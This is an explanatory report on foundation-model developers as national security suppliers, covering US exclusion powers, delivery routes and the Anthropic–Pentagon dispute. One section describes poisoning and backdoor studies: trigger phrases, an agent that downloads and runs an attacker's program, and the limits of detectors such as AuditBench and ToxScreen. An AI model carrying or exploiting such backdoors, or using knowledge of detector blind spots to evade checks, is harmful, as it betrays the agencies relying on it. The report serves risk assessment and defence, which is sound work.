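# AI model developers as suppliers to national security: designation, procurement rules and limits on use in different countries

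## What makes an AI model developer part of a national security supply chain?

A national security supply chain consists of the companies whose goods and services go into the systems a state uses to gather intelligence, command its forces and run its weapons. It has long included makers of aircraft parts, chips, radios and software. Since about 2024 it has also included a few companies that develop foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Governments have begun to treat the presence of these companies in their systems as a security question in its own right, much as they did with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus firm.

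A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that others can then adapt to many tasks. *Trust in foundation models and GenAI* (McKenzie, Janowicz and Kessler, 2025) distinguishes the model from the chatbot built on it: ChatGPT is a product, and a GPT model is the component underneath. In outline, training starts with a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the program, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights each time so that it predicts the text a little better. Further rounds of training make it follow instructions and refuse some of them. The result is a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The most capable models are called frontier models. The developers that recur in US government work are OpenAI,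 Google, Anthropic and xAI, which makes Grok.

### How a model differs from earlier supplies

An engineer who designs a radio can explain what each part is for, and an auditor with an antivirus program's source code can, given time, find the line that sends a file to an outside server. A model's weights contain no such line. The model's behaviour comes from training, and even the developer can work out only fragments of it from the weights. This is a difference of degree, since nobody reads every line of a modern operating system either, but it is a large one. McKenzie and colleagues, writing about non-technical users of geographic data, argue that users who can no longer follow what happens inside a model fall back on trusting the system and the people who built it. A defence ministry has better engineers and can run its own tests, but it too can learn only so much from the weights.

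Faults are also harder to trace in AI systems. In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, Sheh and Geappen (2025) start with processed food, where a batch number lets a manufacturer trace a contaminated ingredient, warn other buyers and recall only the affected packets. They then list the components of a hypothetical AI tool for summarising meetings: the foundation model and its training data, any later fine-tuning, the documents the tool looks up, the operator's standing instructions, and the surrounding software. They argue that risks from separate suppliers more or less add up in most supply chains, but in an AI system they can interact in ways that are hard to deduce. The paper is a survey and proposed taxonomy with no experiments, so this claim rests on reasoning. The reasoning is plausible, since a wrong sentence in a summary has no equivalent of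 a batch number to link it to the component that caused it.

Suppliers also replace their models often, and retraining can change any part of a model's behavior, including parts the developer did not mean to change. Test results therefore apply only to the version tested. Pentagon officials who recommended action against Anthropic in March 2026 based part of their case on "the ability and necessity to continuously update the product". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) objected that the officials had not explained why this made Anthropic riskier than any other company whose software needs regular updates. The objection is partly fair, but a model developer cannot list its changes line by line, as other software makers can. An update takes effect only when someone installs it, and who can do that depends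 on how the model reaches the government.

### Four delivery routes

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who sees the data | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own online service | The supplier | The supplier's systems process it; terms and settings decide what they keep | The supplier |
| A cloud company's secure or classified network | The cloud company, on servers approved for government data | The cloud operator; on a disconnected network, the supplier sees nothing | The supplier prepares new versions; the operator and the government control installation |
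| A prime contractor's product | Whoever hosts the model for the contractor | The contractor and the host | The contractor can swap one model for another; the supplier can offer new versions |
| Downloaded open weights | The government or its contractor | Only those who run the copy | Anyone who holds the copy; the supplier cannot reach it |

A customer using the supplier's own service sends requests over the internet and gets answers back. Anthropic's standard programming interface processes all requests inside Anthropic's own environment, according to Texas DIR's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026), a state security certificate, and the company does not train on customers' prompts by default. Anthropic's *Security and data handling* describes a tighter version for federal agencies, in which requests pass through Anthropic's service to a model inside a boundary that meets FedRAMP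 High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security. The service records details about each request but not its content, and transcripts stay on the user's own machine. Web search queries, however, leave the boundary. The agency's data therefore pass through systems the supplier runs, and the agency relies on the supplier's design and its assurance that the data do not stay there.

Developers can avoid some of that by offering their models through cloud companies. Anthropic put two of its Claude 3 models on Amazon's GovCloud and on an Amazon marketplace for US intelligence agencies, and its *Responsible AI that meets government needs* later listed Amazon's and Google's clouds alongside the company's own service. Google is both developer and cloud provider, since it runs its Gemini models on its own cloud. The Pentagon grades cloud environments by Impact Level. Level 5 is the highest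 for sensitive unclassified data, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Level 6 covers information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 lies above it. These grades cover where data are stored and who can access them, not how a model behaves.

A supplier appears to lose control of its model once the model is running on a classified network. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, stated under oath that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model on an air-gapped system (one with no outside connection), and that the model does not degrade by itself. The District Court noted that the Pentagon's witness did not dispute this. The government's lawyer knew of no evidence against it, though he mentioned an audit in progress. Axios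 reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company repeated the point to an appeals court and added that the Pentagon can test models before deployment. The testimony comes from an interested party, but the government had strong reason to contradict it. It covers the model only after delivery, not what training put into the weights beforehand.

A model's route to a government agency is hardest to see when it runs through a prime contractor. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a company that builds data platforms for government. Other contractors connect a model to their own products, and the agency may deal only with the contractor. The District Court recorded that one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model while serving a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which shows how much of the choice of model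 can lie with the intermediary. Industrial trade associations also asked the court whether code written by Claude and already in products on sale counted as Anthropic's supply. A model's output spreads further than the model itself, and there is no agreement on where this supply chain ends. Sheh and Geappen give an everyday example in which a clinic's tablet receives an update with an AI keyboard, and the staff filling in patient records do not notice.

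A government can download an open-weight model, run it on its own machines and retrain it. The developer cannot monitor, withdraw or repair that copy, so the government has to maintain it. Several governments have barred the app made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but DeepSeek also publishes its model weights, so a rule against the app does not necessarily cover every use of the model.

The way a model reaches a national security customer determines which of the supplier's protections still apply. The District Court described three for the public version of Claude: training that steers the model's behaviour, safeguards that detect and stop harmful activity in real time, and a usage policy, the contractual list of things customers may not do. The effects of training remain in the model's weights wherever it is hosted, unless someone retrains it. Real-time safeguards work only if the host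 runs them. A usage policy binds only those who have agreed to it, directly or through a contractor. Protections can also vary between versions of one supplier's model. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has had different safeguards from the civilian version and a looser usage policy.

### How the Pentagon came to depend on a few companies

In August 2023 the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI. Its findings fed into a new AI Rapid Capabilities Cell with 15 intended uses, from command and control to software development, according to an account carried by the 315th Airlift Wing. Use was still small when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that the senior official James Mazol told a conference that about 80,000 people in the department were using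 generative AI at that time. They mostly used what he called "homebrew" models, from places such as the Air Force's research laboratory.

The department then turned to commercial suppliers. In June 2025 it gave OpenAI a $200 million prototype agreement, due to end in July 2026 according to DefenseScoop. On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the full group of suppliers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each would receive up to $200 million to develop AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) for military and office work. The office was already offering models inside existing platforms, including the Maven Smart System, a military data platform that more than 100,000 personnel now use.

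The four agreements reach their combined ceiling of $800 million only if the office takes up every option, as Breaking Defense (2025) noted at the time. Spending is also a poor guide here to how much the government relies on a developer. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government, and Carahsoft's *Anthropic Solutions for the Public Sector* lists the price as one dollar per agency for a year.

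The number of users is a more informative measure of a developer's place in the supply chain. On 9 December 2025, the War Department (the Pentagon's name for itself since that September) launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its roughly three million military, civilian and contract personnel access to commercial models (War Department, 2025). Gemini was the first model available. The department counted more than 1.3 million users after five months, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports nearly 1.7 million by early July. The portal added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, but not Claude, because of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use.

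In late September Mazol still put the total at 1.7 million users, about half a million of whom seemed to use the tools nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the higher figure in its title to another senior official. The two figures cannot both be right if they count the same thing. Mazol's had not changed since July and may have been out of date.

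All of these counts come from officials who are promoting the platform, and "has used" could include people who tried it only once. The department reported "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months. Even at the top of that range, 1.3 million users would have averaged three or four prompts a week, although some had only just joined. The half-million daily users are better evidence of dependence than the headline totals, but much of their work is clerical, such as the planning documents, logistics and travel forms Vincent mentions.

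Dependence on AI within classified networks could matter more, but the public record contains agreements and few numbers. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals to put AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle later that day, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The list mixes model developers with cloud companies and a chip maker, so it overstates how many independent sources of frontier models the department has. Officials say they want an architecture that prevents "vendor lock". A portal with three rival chatbots makes each easier to drop, but it does little to reduce reliance on the small group as a whole or on the computing power behind it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that the spread of AI into everything "scares me,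 mainly because of capacity".

Some critics thought the department had acted before it understood what it was buying. In comments published by the AI Now Institute, the researcher Heidy Khlaaf argued that independent assessment of a company's claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and that commercial popularity is no substitute for it.

### Critical, high-risk, or a national asset

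A state that relies on a model supplier can classify it in three ways. A critical supplier's failure or withdrawal would do serious damage, so the state may protect it or require it to keep supplying. A high-risk supplier is one the state restricts because of who owns it, controls it or could put pressure on it. A national asset has technology the state wants to keep from rivals, so the government may vet the company's staff and premises, set security rules for the model weights, or require a licence to export them. These are working labels, and different laws and government offices deal with each.

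The three categories overlap because they answer different questions: what the state would lose if the company stopped, who might exploit the company's position, and who else might obtain its products. Anthropic has come close to fitting all three. The Pentagon's security agency spent 18 months vetting it before granting a Top Secret facility clearance, and Anthropic limited its Claude Gov models to customers who work in classified environments. At least in security terms, this is how a state handles an asset. At a single meeting on 24 February 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth threatened the company with two opposite measures if it kept its limits on use. He could designate it a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the interest of national defence, to compel it to supply its models as essential to national security.

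The District Court called this a contradiction, but both descriptions can be true. A government can depend heavily on a company it distrusts, and many telecoms networks ran for years on equipment from a maker their governments were trying to remove. The remedies do conflict, because an agency cannot both expel a supplier and force it to stay. The Pentagon chose to expel Anthropic and allowed about six months for the removal, which suggests that it could not stop using Claude immediately. The high-risk label also fits loosely, because the Pentagon's complaint concerned Anthropic's contract terms, conduct and technical access, and no foreign owner was involved. A federal judge ruled the designation illegal in August 2026.

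The same American companies fall into different categories for other countries. A European or Asian ministry that relies on Gemini or ChatGPT for its work may come to regard the supplier as critical, but also as high-risk, because Washington can put pressure on the company and the ministry's own government cannot prevent it. If the company is a national asset, it is another country's asset.

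## How could a model supplier harm a government that relies on it, and can testing show it?

A government that treats a model supplier as high-risk needs some idea of what damage it fears. We can distinguish seven kinds of damage, each of which depends on a different thing the supplier controls. Most of them can result from a mistake, a commercial decision or a court order, without anyone intending harm.

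### What the supplier would have to control

The harm researchers have studied most is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour in the model's weights. The model works normally until a particular input, called the trigger, appears in a prompt and makes it do something else, such as write insecure code. A supplier that controls training can plant a backdoor that works without any further contact with the customer, so running the model on an isolated network does not keep it out. Backdoors are normally deliberate, but the supplier need not be responsible. Developers train their models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish text meant to create a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that benign failures can also leave behaviour that resembles a backdoor.

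A model can also serve its user badly on one subject without any trigger. The supplier may have trained it to avoid topics that the supplier's home government censors, which again requires only control over training. The training text may also contain little about a region or language, without anyone having intended the gap. An analyst who gets good summaries about nine countries will probably trust a poor one about a tenth.

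A supplier that controls which version of a model answers requests can harm a government without meaning to, because a new version that is better on average may still be worse at one agency's task. Sheh and Geappen include a system becoming "silently degraded" among the failures an organisation should plan for. This kind of failure is harder for users to notice than a crash.

A model's refusals are usually deliberate but rarely hostile. They come from its training, real-time filters or the usage policy, all of which the supplier controls. They can also be accidental, as when a filter meant to stop people from writing malware blocks a government analyst who is studying it.

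A government's prompts can reveal as much as its documents. Someone who reads a week of questions about fuel storage at one port can tell what the planners are thinking about. A supplier can see prompts only if it runs the service or receives its logs. Even if it has no wish to read them, an intruder, a careless employee or a court in the supplier's own country could expose them.

If a supplier's security is weak, third parties can attack the government through it. A thief who copies the weights gains the model's capability and can study the copy to find weaknesses in systems that use the original. Microsoft describes two forms of tampering. An attacker can hide in a model's files malicious code that runs as soon as the model is loaded, and ordinary malware scanners are the main defence. An attacker can also alter what the weights have learned, which malware scanners do not check for.

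Finally, a supplier may stop providing its model if it ends the contract, goes bankrupt, loses a data centre or obeys an order from its own government. This can harm the customer only if the supplier controls access to the model, or controls renewal and support when the customer already has a copy.

The delivery route determines how much of this a supplier could actually do.

| Harm | Supplier's own online service | Secure or classified cloud network | Prime contractor's product | Downloaded open weights |
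|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour | Possible; the customer cannot inspect the weights | Possible; the contract decides who may inspect the weights | Possible; the agency may not know which model it is using | Possible; the government can inspect and retrain its copy |
| Bias or weak subjects | Possible; the customer can test answers and adjust instructions | Same, with retraining if the contract allows it | Same; the contractor's own instructions may add to the problem | Possible; the government can retrain |
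| Update changes behaviour | The supplier can do it at any time | The supplier shapes the next version; the operator and government decide whether to install it | The contractor can also switch models | The copy stays as it is until its holder changes it |
| Refusal of tasks | Through training, filters and usage policy | Through training and contract terms; filters only if the host runs them | As for the host, plus terms the contractor has accepted | Through training and licence terms; the holder can retrain |
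| Access to prompts and data | The supplier's systems process them | The cloud operator may have access; the supplier has none if the network is disconnected | The contractor and host may have access | The supplier has none, if the surrounding software sends nothing out |
| Theft or tampering | An attacker can strike at the supplier | At the supplier before delivery, or at the cloud operator | At any company in the chain | Theft hardly matters, as the weights are public; someone can alter a copy on a download site |
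| Withdrawal | Immediate | The supplier cannot switch off the installed copy; it can end updates and support | The contractor may find a substitute, or may stop too | The supplier cannot recall the copy; it can stop publishing new ones |

No way of deploying a supplier's model removes every harm. Even an agency that runs the model on a disconnected network depends on the supplier for the next version. If it refuses that version, it keeps an ageing model while others adopt newer ones, so the supplier regains its influence over a few years.

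### How much poisoned text it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data to poison the model. For a large model, even a small percentage is an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. Each training set also included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

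The measure was the rise in perplexity, roughly how improbable the model's output is as text, when the trigger was added to 300 test prompts. A rise of more than 50 means the writing has visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work reliably at any size. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the training text, which for 250 documents was 0.00016% in the largest model.

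Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to train into a model, though, and would be of little use to a spy. Anthropic's summary warns that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and adds that an attacker's harder problem is getting chosen text into a developer's dataset. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and found that more training on clean data slowly weakened it.

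A follow-up a year later tested more harmful behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer. The poisoned text taught the models to issue a command that downloads a program from an attacker's server and runs it, and this behaviour survived the clean training. Given a trigger that occurs naturally in the target's own files, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. The agents never issued it on a standard set of harmless prompts.

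Counting one success in 32, as those figures do, favours the attacker, although Hu and colleagues reply that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. The dose was also more than 200 times the amount in the 250 documents of the 2025 study. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens (word fragments), or about 100 million tokens. When Hu and colleagues cut the dose to roughly the 2025 amount, the largest model's success rate was still above zero, which is a weaker result. When the attacker had to slip an unusual trigger into something the agent would read, the rate was 10.5% even at the full dose. So a few hundred web pages can plant something in a model, but these experiments do not show that they can reliably plant something dangerous in a frontier model.

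If outsiders can poison a model through public text, finding a backdoor does not prove that the supplier put it there. A law aimed at hostile suppliers may therefore be poorly suited to such a case. A government that only wants to avoid the damage has the same problem whoever planted the backdoor.

### What the detectors find

Work on detection sped up in 2026, and the results depend heavily on what the tester can see. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to test 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained not to confess. The agent questioned each version and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. It was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had a second model generate many pieces of text for the tested version to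 continue. Ten guesses is a generous allowance, but the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might do better.

Most other methods need access to the model's weights. The scanner that Microsoft released in February 2026 relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise and leak the data used to poison them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had at most 14 billion parameters. The scanner had more difficulty with backdoors whose output varies, such as those that produce different insecure code each time.

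*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, with about 800 poisoned models of up to 70 billion parameters. Three automated search methods never recovered the planted trigger. A much cruder method, which tried some 24,000 candidate words to see which set off the bad behaviour, ranked the true trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had put the true trigger in the candidate list, so the result shows that a tester might recognise a trigger when trying it, not that they could find an unknown one. On some models, so many harmless words also caused the bad behaviour that the real trigger did not stand out. One type of backdoor had no trigger word and made the model hostile whenever a certain person was mentioned.

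*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to search for hidden behaviour without guessing the words that trigger it. The researchers took a model they assumed to be clean and trained it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part, so the two diverge on prompts near the trigger. The researchers also tested the method on a form of bias, political censorship in the Chinese model Qwen2.5. The better of their two measures scored 0.54 for ranking the relevant subjects and the other scored 0.30, on a scale where random order averages 0.16 and perfect order scores 1. The test prompts included a few groups that the researchers had deliberately placed near the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain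 some.

Two papers from November 2026 report perfect scores under narrow conditions. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors by reading the weights without running the model. Both models tested were tiny by current standards, and an attacker who knows the detection rule can train a backdoor to evade it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models tested, after a screen had removed six others that did not show their hidden behaviour clearly enough. The researchers had fixed the screen's rules in advance, but an intelligence agency would most want to catch the faint behaviours that the screen excluded.

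These are real advances for one year, but the experimenters had planted nearly every behaviour they were looking for, and in models much less capable than the most advanced ones. The detectors also require access to a model's weights. A government can therefore run them on the published weights of a Chinese developer it distrusts, but not on an American model that it reaches only through the supplier's service.

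### What an acceptance test can rule out

An acceptance test is the set of checks a buyer runs before taking delivery. Suppose an agency tests a model on 3,000 prompts drawn at random from its normal work and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.1%, so the agency can be fairly confident that failures are rarer than one in a thousand. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of clean tests.

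The arithmetic holds only for prompts like the ones in the sample, and a backdoor's trigger is designed to be unlike them, so more tests of the same sort do not help much. General ability scores do not help either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after their initial training, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Hughes and colleagues did find one possible warning sign on a test of truthfulness, where some poisoned models' scores moved by up to 10%. They could see this because they had trained a clean version of each model to compare it with, which a customer seldom has.

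Acceptance tests are much better at finding the less dramatic harms. An agency can run the model on its actual tasks and count the refusals, or ask the same question about twenty countries and compare the answers. Repeating these tests on each new version before installing it should reveal most changes that matter to the agency's work. If the model runs on the supplier's own service, however, the results apply only to the model that answered that day, and the agency has to take the supplier's word that it hasn't changed. Prompts also cannot show whether a supplier keeps logs or intends to renew a contract. For that, an agency needs network monitoring, audits and contract terms.

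No test clears a model completely, so some of the protection has to come after installation. *Compositional Threat Analysis* distinguishes finding a trigger from noticing when a model starts to misbehave, which may be easier. It cites experiments in which a simple detector reading a model's internal activity told misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly, though the models were built for the purpose. Restricting an agent's access also helps. The backdoor in the experiment by Hu and colleagues has to fetch a program from outside, which an agent with no outside connection cannot do. Such an agent could still carry out a destructive command that needs no download, so its permissions inside the network matter too.

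### Bills of materials and NIST guidance

Software buyers can partly address the problem of unknown components with a software bill of materials, which lists what a product contains. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, users can check the list to see whether they have it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA argued in 2023 that such lists should include AI models and their data. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the seven countries' cyber agencies, published voluntary guidance on the minimum contents of a version covering AI.

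Under the guidance, the list should give the name, version and producer of each model, the earlier model it came from, the origin of its training data, and the routes by which data flow to outside services. It should also include a hash of the weights, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file, even to a single number, changes the code. An agency that records the hash of the version it tested can check that the same file is running on its classified network. This is a good way to detect tampering after the test and unannounced updates, provided someone trustworthy can read the file. If the person compiling the list has no access to the file, as with many online services, the guidance is to mark the hash "unknown".

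A hash cannot show that the original model was sound, because a poisoned model also has a valid hash. The entry on data origins is also too coarse to catch poisoning. An accurate entry might read "web crawling", which would not reveal 250 poisoned documents among many millions. A bill of materials is probably most useful when an agency buys through a prime contractor and may not know whose model it has bought. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group itself calls the list insufficient unless buyers connect it to tools that track known vulnerabilities. The group also considered an entry for how much a system can decide by itself, but left it out.

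In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies the wider guidance, and much of it is unfinished. Its completed work includes a catalogue of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. By the OECD's description, the catalogue covers attacks through the supply chain and assesses the limits of the defences against each kind of attack. A cybersecurity profile for AI came out as a preliminary draft in December 2025, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still lists the comments as under review. ("SI" is for "Super Intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI.)

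NIST plans more detailed controls for model weights and training data, with a separate set for developers, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page offers only a concept paper and an outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, which scores or classifies things, and not the language models that agencies are now installing. According to *Cyber AI Profiles*, by the lawyers Farmer and Abutouq, the December draft asks organisations to keep inventories of their models, verify where training data came from, and put AI-specific terms in their contracts. An agency can add such terms before the text is final, and a right to inspect weights or approve updates is easier to get before signing a contract than after.

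## What powers does the United States have to exclude a supplier?

An American agency that distrusts a model supplier can usually buy from someone else. Even the judge who ruled against the Pentagon in August 2026 accepted that it may choose its own AI vendor (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, Northern District of California, 2026). But choosing another vendor does little to keep out a model that is built into a prime contractor's product, and it doesn't stop other agencies from buying from the supplier. Congress and successive presidents have created stronger powers, mostly with Chinese and Russian technology in mind. The procurement statutes call a supplier a "source".

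| Power | Who decides | Finding required | Notice to the supplier | Reach | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 | The secretaries of defence, the army, the navy and the air force | Exclusion is necessary to reduce supply chain risk, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The statute requires none | National security systems and items bought for them | Federal district courts; withholding the reasons rules out at least bid protests |
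| Section 4713 | The head of any executive agency | The same two findings, after officials report a significant risk | 30 days to reply, or a later reply in urgent cases | That agency's purchases of almost any information technology | D.C. Circuit only |
| Council order | Homeland Security, Defense or the Director of National Intelligence, on the Council's recommendation | Supply chain risk under the Council's criteria | 30 days to reply | Purchases and installed products, for part or all of the government | D.C. Circuit only |
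| Section 889 | Congress | None; the law names the companies | None | All agencies, and contractors that use the equipment | Constitutional challenge |
| Commerce Department rules | The Commerce Department | A link to a foreign adversary, and an undue or unacceptable risk | 30 days to answer an initial decision | Private sales as well as government ones | Federal courts |
| Suspension and debarment | An agency's debarring official | Misconduct, or other evidence that the company is not a responsible contractor | 30 days to reply; a suspension can start at once | New contracts across the executive branch | Federal district courts |

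### Section 3252

Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left Pentagon networks open to attack through their components. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

Before using the power, a secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials, then state in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Congress must also receive a notice before the exclusion that summarises the risk assessment and explains why milder measures would not be enough. For an AI model, milder measures might include testing each new version or telling one contractor to switch to a competitor's model.

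The statute does not give the supplier a hearing. The Northern District of California supposed that this is because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no right to due process. A secretary may also withhold the reasons if disclosing them would be more dangerous than withholding them. In that case the statute bars review in a bid protest (a losing bidder's complaint) or in federal court, though its wording leaves some doubt about whether it bars every lawsuit or only protests. In its standard warning to bidders, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), the Pentagon says it may also rely on non-public information about them, including intelligence.

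The procedure used to be stricter. Until December 2024, the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer had to recommend an exclusion jointly, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, and the risk had to be "significant". Congress removed these requirements, along with a limit on how far down a secretary could delegate the decision, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. The Pentagon never updated its own regulations to match, so they still required the intelligence assessment when it used section 3252 against Anthropic in March 2026.

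The power covers only national security systems, which are those used for intelligence, cryptology, or command of forces or weapons, those critical to military or intelligence missions, and those that hold classified information. It generally does not cover payroll and similar office systems. The Northern District of California found nothing in the statute that extends the power to other agencies or lets the Pentagon make contractors drop a supplier from unrelated work. According to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, government lawyers agreed in court that a contractor could still write software for a national security system using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a general licence.

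### Section 4713 and the Council's orders

Section 4713 comes from the *SECURE Technology Act* (2018), which contains the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The section gives every agency head a similar power over a much wider range of purchases, including cloud services and any product with embedded information technology.

The supplier gets more protection in return. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly report a significant risk. The supplier then learns of their recommendation, and of the reasons as far as security allows, and has 30 days to respond. The agency head can make the two findings and notify Congress only after considering that response and consulting the agency's head of information security. The agency must review the decision every year, and it cannot exclude a company solely because it is foreign-owned.

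An agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can exclude the supplier before giving it a chance to respond, which it then gets afterwards. Congress originally set the whole exclusion power to expire in 2023, but the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* now lists the expiry date as 31 December 2033.

An excluded supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases against the government. The judges do not hold a trial. They review the record the officials relied on, and the government can show them classified evidence that the supplier never sees. The court can overturn a decision that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, outside the statute, poorly supported by the record or procedurally wrong. Section 3252 does not send challenges to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits in two places.

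The 2018 act also created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which has members from seven departments and offices and a chair from the White House budget office. The Council can recommend an exclusion order, which bars purchases, or a removal order, which requires agencies to remove what they have already installed. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether to issue orders for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies and the most restricted intelligence systems. If all three issue exclusion orders, the exclusion can cover the whole government. An order can also exclude a product without excluding its maker, whereas an agency acting under section 4713 can exclude only a source.

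Contractors do much of the enforcement. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a standard contract clause requires them to check a government website for new orders at least every three months. A contractor that finds an excluded product in its work must report it within three business days and set out a remedy within ten. A&O Shearman notes that the clause covers products used "as part of the performance" of a contract, whether or not the government receives them. Section 4713, read aggressively, could therefore forbid the use of Claude Code that section 3252 allows.

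The Energy Department has a similar power for nuclear weapons and related systems. This power includes banning awards to a risky source for up to two years, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*.

### Huawei, Kaspersky and the older routes

Congress can also pass laws that restrict suppliers by name. Section 889 of the defence act for 2019 bars agencies from buying telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE when it forms an essential part of a system. The same rule applies to some surveillance equipment from three other Chinese companies. Section 889 also bars agencies from contracting with any company that uses the banned equipment in an essential role, even in work unrelated to the government. Sections 3252 and 4713 do not restrict a contractor's private business this broadly. Section 889, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Public Contracts*, exempts connections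 to other companies' networks, such as roaming, and equipment that cannot redirect or reveal users' data.

Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it by name without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. A federal court in Texas rejected the claim in 2020. Congress has since used the same method against DeepSeek. A ban of this kind is hard to challenge but covers only what Congress thought to include. The Huawei ban covers telecoms equipment, which may not include the AI models that Huawei also develops.

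In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software, and that December Congress banned it throughout the federal government. Kaspersky raised the same constitutional objection as Huawei, but the D.C. Circuit rejected it in 2018, holding that Congress had acted to protect federal networks, not to punish the company. Private customers could still buy the software.

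The Commerce Department can block deals in technology from anyone owned by, controlled by or subject to the direction of a foreign adversary, including China and Russia. Its rules rest on a 2019 executive order and on emergency powers over foreign trade. In June 2024, in its first final decision under the rules, the department barred the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from new sales in the United States from July and from supplying updates from late September. It reasoned that the Russian government could compel Kaspersky to cooperate, and that antivirus software can read customers' files, deliver malicious code or withhold vital updates. It also noted that other companies build Kaspersky's software into products sold under their own names. Kaspersky replied that the department had based its decision on geopolitics and theoretical concerns without properly examining its products.

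Most of that reasoning would apply to a Chinese model supplier that runs its own online service, but not to an American developer, even one on bad terms with the Pentagon, unless the department could show a link to a foreign adversary.

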